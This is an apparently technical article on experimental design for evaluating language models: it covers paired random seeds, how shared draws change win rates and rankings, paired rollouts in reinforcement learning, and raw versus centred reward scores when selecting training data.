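A pilot can detect this before the main experiment. With 100 prompts and four matched pairs each, the estimate of C has a standard error of about 0.012 if scores are roughly normal, so a true value of −0.04 would usually be distinguishable from zero. If the estimate is clearly negative, the experimenter should use independent draws. If it is close to zero, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues found for very different models, the choice makes little difference.

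### Paired seeds in an economic simulation

Correlations can be much higher when a seed controls more than the choice of tokens. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025), a single-author preprint, compares two versions of a simulated economy in which 100 households learn how much to work and save while a government learns how to tax them. In one version, the government can also pay everyone a basic income. Sharma trained both versions with the same 22 seeds and repeated this for three government goals: raising output, reducing inequality, and a mixture of the two.

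Across seeds, the two versions' results correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 for output per person and 0.68 to 0.96 for wealth inequality. The table gives the effects of basic income under the mixed goal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Paired 95% interval | Unpaired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
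| Wealth inequality | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income inequality | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Taxes as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

Both intervals come from the same 44 runs, but the unpaired calculation ignores which runs shared a seed. Its interval for wealth inequality is 4.6 times as wide as the paired one. Matching the paired interval with independent seeds would take about 21 times as many runs.

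(Not every economic claim in the preprint holds up. Its text says that basic income also reduced income inequality when the government's only goal was to reduce inequality, but its own table gives a change of +0.002, with a paired interval from −0.021 to 0.026.)

Each seed fixes the starting conditions, the random events in the economy and the noise in the learning process for a whole training run. Sharma suggests that each run settles into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that basic income only makes small adjustments within it. In support, the two versions' average output under the same seed typically differed by less than 15 percent of the variation across seeds. Two language model responses have no similar constraint keeping them close once their texts diverge, so the correlations above 0.9 are a poor guide to what shared token draws can produce.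 A closer parallel would be fine-tuning a model with and without an intervention, using the same training seed for both.

When the correlation is zero, a paired t-test typically gives a wider interval than an unpaired one because it has half the degrees of freedom. The interval would typically be 3 percent wider with 22 seeds and 20 percent wider with five, so Sharma's claim that pairing loses nothing in this case is nearly true with 22 seeds but not with five. Sharma also acknowledges that a negative correlation would reverse the advantage of pairing. The study used only one simulator and one intervention, so it can't show how often that happens.

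### Win rates change with the matching

Sharing draws does not change the average difference D, but it can change any statistic computed by classifying each pair of responses and then averaging. The most common such statistic is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which one condition's response scores higher.

In the earlier yes-or-no example, condition 1 wins 28 percent of comparisons and loses 18 percent with independent draws, but wins 10 percent and loses none with shared draws. The win rate minus the loss rate is 10 percentage points either way. When scores are 0 or 1, the difference Y_1 − Y_0 is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, so the win rate minus the loss rate equals the average difference, which doesn't depend on how the experimenter matches the responses.

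The win rate alone has no such protection, and with three or more models it can change the ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts, each with one better and one worse answer. They average each model's win rate over both prompts and both opponents.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the better answer, prompt 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Chance of the better answer, prompt 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
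| Average chance | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.695 |
| Win rate, independent draws | 0.1545 | 0.1568 | 0.1623 |
| Win rate, shared draws | 0.0525 | 0.0225 | 0.0300 |

With independent draws, model 1 beats model 2 when it gives the better answer and model 2 doesn't. This has probability 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.208 on the first prompt and 1.00 × 0.10 = 0.100 on the second, an average of 0.154. With shared draws, model 2 gives the better answer to the first prompt whenever model 1 does, so model 1 never wins there. It still wins with probability 0.10 on the second prompt, so its average is 0.05. The same calculation against model 3 gives 0.155 with independent draws and 0.055 with shared draws.

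Model 3 therefore ranks first with independent draws, but model 1 ranks first with shared draws. These win rates are exact, not estimates, so more data wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

A win rate counts only wins, so it treats a tie the same as a loss. Subtracting each model's losses from its wins gives +0.0075 for model 1, 0 for model 3 and −0.0075 for model 2 under both kinds of draws. This ranks the models in the order of their average chances. Counting a tie as half a win gives the same order.

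In this example, the ranking with shared draws matches the average scores, but it's easy to construct one where it doesn't. Suppose one model always gives the better answer to the first prompt and never to the second, while two identical models each give it 55 percent of the time on both prompts. The first model has a lower average score, 0.50 against 0.55, but with shared draws it ranks first, with a win rate of 0.225 against about 0.14 for each of the others. With independent draws, the others' win rates rise to 0.26 and the first model ranks last. The plain win rate isn't a reliable substitute for the average score with either kind of draw.

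Sharing draws can also change wins minus losses when scores take more than two values. Suppose a response has three equally likely opening words. In condition 0, they lead to answers scoring 0, 1 and 2, and in condition 1, the same words lead to answers scoring 1, 2 and 0. Both conditions average 1. With independent draws, each condition wins a third of the comparisons and the rest are ties. If shared draws always produce the same opening word in both conditions, condition 1 wins two-thirds of the comparisons and loses one-third, so it appears better even though both conditions have the same distribution of scores.

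Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested for such changes using 500 questions from Chatbot Arena users and the six Llama models from their benchmark tests. The models wrote short answers to each question with ten different seeds, and GPT-4o chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. Sharing draws generally lowered the win rates, partly because it produced more ties, and the changes were statistically significant for similar models. With shared draws, the 8-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter model tied with the original 24 percent more often.

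With independent draws, the original and the 8-bit version had average win rates of 0.386 and 0.383, which were too close to separate, so they tied for first place. With shared draws, the rates were 0.367 and 0.356, and only the original ranked first. The tie became a clear lead, but the order of the six estimates stayed the same, unlike in the three-model example, where there was a reversal.

One paper concludes that a model's apparent advantage in existing rankings may come from the randomness of generation. But the win rate with independent draws answers a sensible question: if a user gets one response from each model, how often is the first model's better? It's harder to say what a user would learn from the shared-draw win rate, because it also depends on the sampler. Changing the sampler can change which responses are paired without changing either model's distribution of responses.

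An experimenter can get the independent-draw win rate from existing matched pairs. If each prompt has K pairs and each pair uses new draws, response i in one condition and response j in the other have independent draws whenever i and j differ. Comparing all K(K − 1) such combinations on each prompt gives the independent-draw rate. This requires no extra scoring with a reward model, because each response already has a score, but a judge that compares two responses at a time would have to make the extra comparisons.

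With one response per condition, the share of prompts improved is the share on which the intervention's single response happened to score higher. People often misread it as the share on which the intervention raises the average score, meaning that d(x) is positive. The table gives the expected share of prompts improved in the running example if effects and sampling noise are normally distributed.

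| Comparison on each prompt | Variance of the difference | Prompts that appear improved |
|---|---|---|
| One response each, independent draws | 0.42 | 53% |
| One response each, shared draws | 0.22 | 54% |
| Average of eight responses each, shared draws | 0.045 | 59% |
| True averages | 0.02 | 64% |

The intervention is the same in every row. Sampling noise moves the share towards 50 percent, so two experiments with different designs could produce different shares for identical models. Estimating the true share from D and V_d requires assuming a shape for the distribution of effects. Without that assumption, the experimenter needs many responses to each prompt.

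### Less noisy rewards can mean noisier training

Developers also use reward comparisons to train models. In group-relative reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at the same task, and training makes the rollouts with above-average rewards more likely. When an AI agent uses tools, one rollout may receive a lower reward than another only because a database happened to fail.

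An obvious remedy is to give every rollout in the group the same failures. A single-author preprint by Sakib calls these "paired rollouts". The event-keyed draws described earlier keep the failures aligned, while each rollout samples its own tokens. Sakib cites forerunners in reinforcement learning. PEGASUS (2000) fixes a simulator's randomness while searching for a good policy, and the "vine" method from TRPO (2015) uses common random numbers to compare actions.

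Sakib splits the variance of the reward on one task into a part due to the environment and a part due to everything else. Sharing the environment removes the first part from the difference between two rollouts. In tests with tool faults, the environment's share was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 after, so pairing removed between a third and half of the variance. That share depends heavily on the simulator. The first version of the simulator gave only 0.03, and Sakib changed the environment before the main study.

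But training uses reward differences to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights, and a shared failure can make this estimate noisier. In Sakib's counterexample, a model with one adjustable weight chooses between a right and a wrong action with equal probability. The grader records a right action as wrong 10 percent of the time. Each group has eight rollouts, and the grader's errors are either independent or shared by the whole group.

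| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference between two rewards | 0.495 | 0.450 |
| Variance of the gradient | 0.0026 | 0.0058 |

A group in which four rollouts choose the right action shows why these move in opposite directions. Each of the four adds 0.0625 to the gradient, for a total of 0.25. With independent errors, the grader usually misses none or one of them, so the total seldom falls far, and its variance is 4 × 0.0625² × 0.09 = 0.0014. With shared errors, the grader misses all four or none, so the total is 0.25 nine times out of ten and zero otherwise. The variance is then 0.25² × 0.09 = 0.0056, four times as large. The average gradient is 0.225 in both cases.

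Sakib derives the exact condition for this type of grader error. Let r_i be 1 if rollout i really succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let s_i be the gradient of the log probability of its actions, and s̄ the average of s_i over the n rollouts. Without grader errors, the group's gradient is the sum of the contributions

h_i = r_i (s_i − s̄) / n

A shared error removes the whole sum, while independent errors remove terms one at a time. Sharing the errors therefore reduces the gradient's variance exactly when

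E‖Σ h_i‖² < E Σ ‖h_i‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. In other words, the squared length of the total has to be smaller on average than the sum of the squared lengths. This fails in the counterexample because there is only one weight and every success pushes it the same way. It holds if the contributions partly cancel, which is more likely in a model with millions of weights. When Sakib measured both sides on a real language model, the left side was 19 to 27 percent of the right.

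Pairing also prevents grader errors from creating false differences between equally successful rollouts. When all eight rollouts in a group succeeded, independent errors led to lower scores for some of them, and training then penalized correct behaviour. This happened in 56 percent of such groups with independent errors and in none with shared errors. But pairing can also make all the rewards in a group identical, which leaves nothing to compare. Under tool faults, this happened in 52 to 54 percent of paired groups and about 13 percent of unpaired groups.

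To test whether paired rollouts help learning, Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter model on the simulated back-office tasks, using three seeds for each design. The main criterion, set in advance but after one pilot run had finished, was that average success during training had to be at least 3 percentage points higher with paired rollouts, with a positive difference for every seed.

| Paired minus independent | Tool faults | Grader errors |
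|---|---|---|
| Average success during training | +3.7 points | +0.3 points |
| 95 percent interval | −0.4 to 7.8 | −2.9 to 3.3 |
| Individual seeds | +5.4, −0.2, +5.9 | +0.1, +2.0, −1.3 |
| Final success | +5.1 points | +1.4 points |
| Main criterion | Missed | Missed |

Under tool faults, the final success rate was higher with paired rollouts for all three seeds, but both main criteria failed, and three seeds are too few to estimate well how much training runs vary. Repeating one paired run from the grader-error experiment on different hardware changed its average success by 5 points, far more than the 0.3-point effect of pairing.

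At eight checkpoints from two of the runs trained with tool faults, sharing random draws cut gradient variance by 21 to 30 percent for grader errors and by 40 to 63 percent for tool faults. One of those runs was the paired run that did slightly worse than its unpaired counterpart, so lower gradient variance didn't guarantee faster learning.

*OSCC* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared actions in Leduc poker, a very small version of poker, using the same hidden cards and later chance events for each action. Across 100,000 comparisons, this reduced the variance of the difference in winnings by 56 percent. But in a training test with three seeds, the players trained with independent draws ended up harder to exploit on every seed than those trained with shared draws.

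Their remedy is to choose what to share based on the estimated noise in the gradient and the resources sampling takes. The method tries independent draws, shared hidden cards, shared later events, and both kinds of sharing. It uses independent draws unless a confidence bound shows that another option is better. In a test with three possible actions, this gave a gradient noise of 0.078, compared with 0.092 when they chose the option with the least noisy differences in winnings. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) predict the reward another action would have earned if the environment had behaved the same way, and use that prediction as the baseline for judging the action taken. They prove conditions under which this reduces the gradient's variance. The variance of reward differences is therefore the wrong number to minimise when training a model. The gradient's variance is itself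 only a partial substitute for measuring whether the trained model improves.

### Choosing responses across prompts

Taking the difference between two scores on a prompt discards how high the scores were, which matters for some decisions. For example, a team collecting training data may want the best 30 percent of responses across all prompts, which requires comparing responses to different prompts.

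Suppose the team can keep two of the four responses below. The centred score is the raw score minus the average for that prompt.

| Response | Raw score | Centred score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first response | 3.0 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Prompt A, second response | 2.8 | −0.1 | 3 |
| Prompt B, first response | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Prompt B, second response | 0.4 | −0.3 | 1 |

Selecting by raw score gives both responses to prompt A, with an average rating of 3.5. Selecting by centred score gives the first response to each prompt, with an average rating of 3.0. Centring preserves the ranking within each prompt but removes the information that both responses to prompt A are better than both responses to prompt B.

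Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. They selected the 454 highest-scoring responses twice, once by raw score and once after subtracting each prompt's average score on twelve separate reference responses. Subtracting the average lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected responses for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and all six 95 percent intervals excluded zero.

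These losses are large compared with the possible gains from selection. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83, the raw scores gave 3.20 to 3.33, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73. In the worst case, centring removed at least two-thirds of the raw scores' advantage over random selection.

The loss comes entirely from replacing selected responses to some prompts with responses to others. For the reward model that lost most, centring replaced half of the selected responses. The removed responses had an average rating of 3.31 and the added ones 2.65, so the average rating of the selection changed by 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. For the model that lost least, centring replaced 23 percent of the responses, and the gap in ratings was smaller.

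The result mostly held in other tests. On an instruction-following test, centring lowered the share of selected responses that met every requirement by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, it reduced the amount of important content in the selected summaries for five of the six reward models and barely changed it for the sixth. Two Claude models acting as judges also selected less helpful HelpSteer responses after centring.

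Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then trained reward models to test whether learning the right level helps. One version learned each prompt's average human rating as well as the differences between its responses, while another learned only the differences. With 1.7 billion parameters and five seeds for each version, the second ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1 percent versus 75.3), but the responses it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower on average. A reward model chosen for its accuracy in paired comparisons may therefore be a poor choice for filtering a dataset.

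Raw levels are still not trustworthy in general. Part of the level is an arbitrary offset, and HelpSteer suits raw scores because its human ratings differ between prompts. Cutoffs also transfer poorly between datasets. For five of the six reward models, a score threshold that kept 30 percent of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2. In a preliminary test, the researchers fine-tuned language models on the two kinds of selected data and found no difference in the results. A team that filters data should test the selection by having people rate a sample of the responses each scoring method keeps. A team that only picks the best of several responses to one prompt can ignore the level, because centring can't change which response scores highest.

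### Precise scores and actual quality

More prompts make the estimate of D more precise, but D is still a difference in reward score. In the running example with shared draws, 69,000 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 0.002. If half of the 0.05 effect came from the reward model giving higher scores to a certain style, the narrow interval would still centre on 0.05.

Reward models make many errors when scoring quality. Even the more accurate of the two versions above disagreed with the human ratings on about a quarter of the pairs in which people had rated one response higher than the other.

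Human ratings are more direct evidence of quality, but they are noisier than the running example's reward scores. On HelpSteer, 74 percent of the variance in ratings lies within prompts. If all of that is independent noise in each condition, the paired variance is at least 1.48 times the ratings' variance. Detecting an improvement of 0.05 standard deviations would then take about 4,650 prompts, with both responses rated on each. A check on 500 prompts could reliably detect only effects of about 0.15 standard deviations or larger. It could detect serious harm from an intervention that raises reward scores, but would usually be too small to confirm a gain of 0.05.
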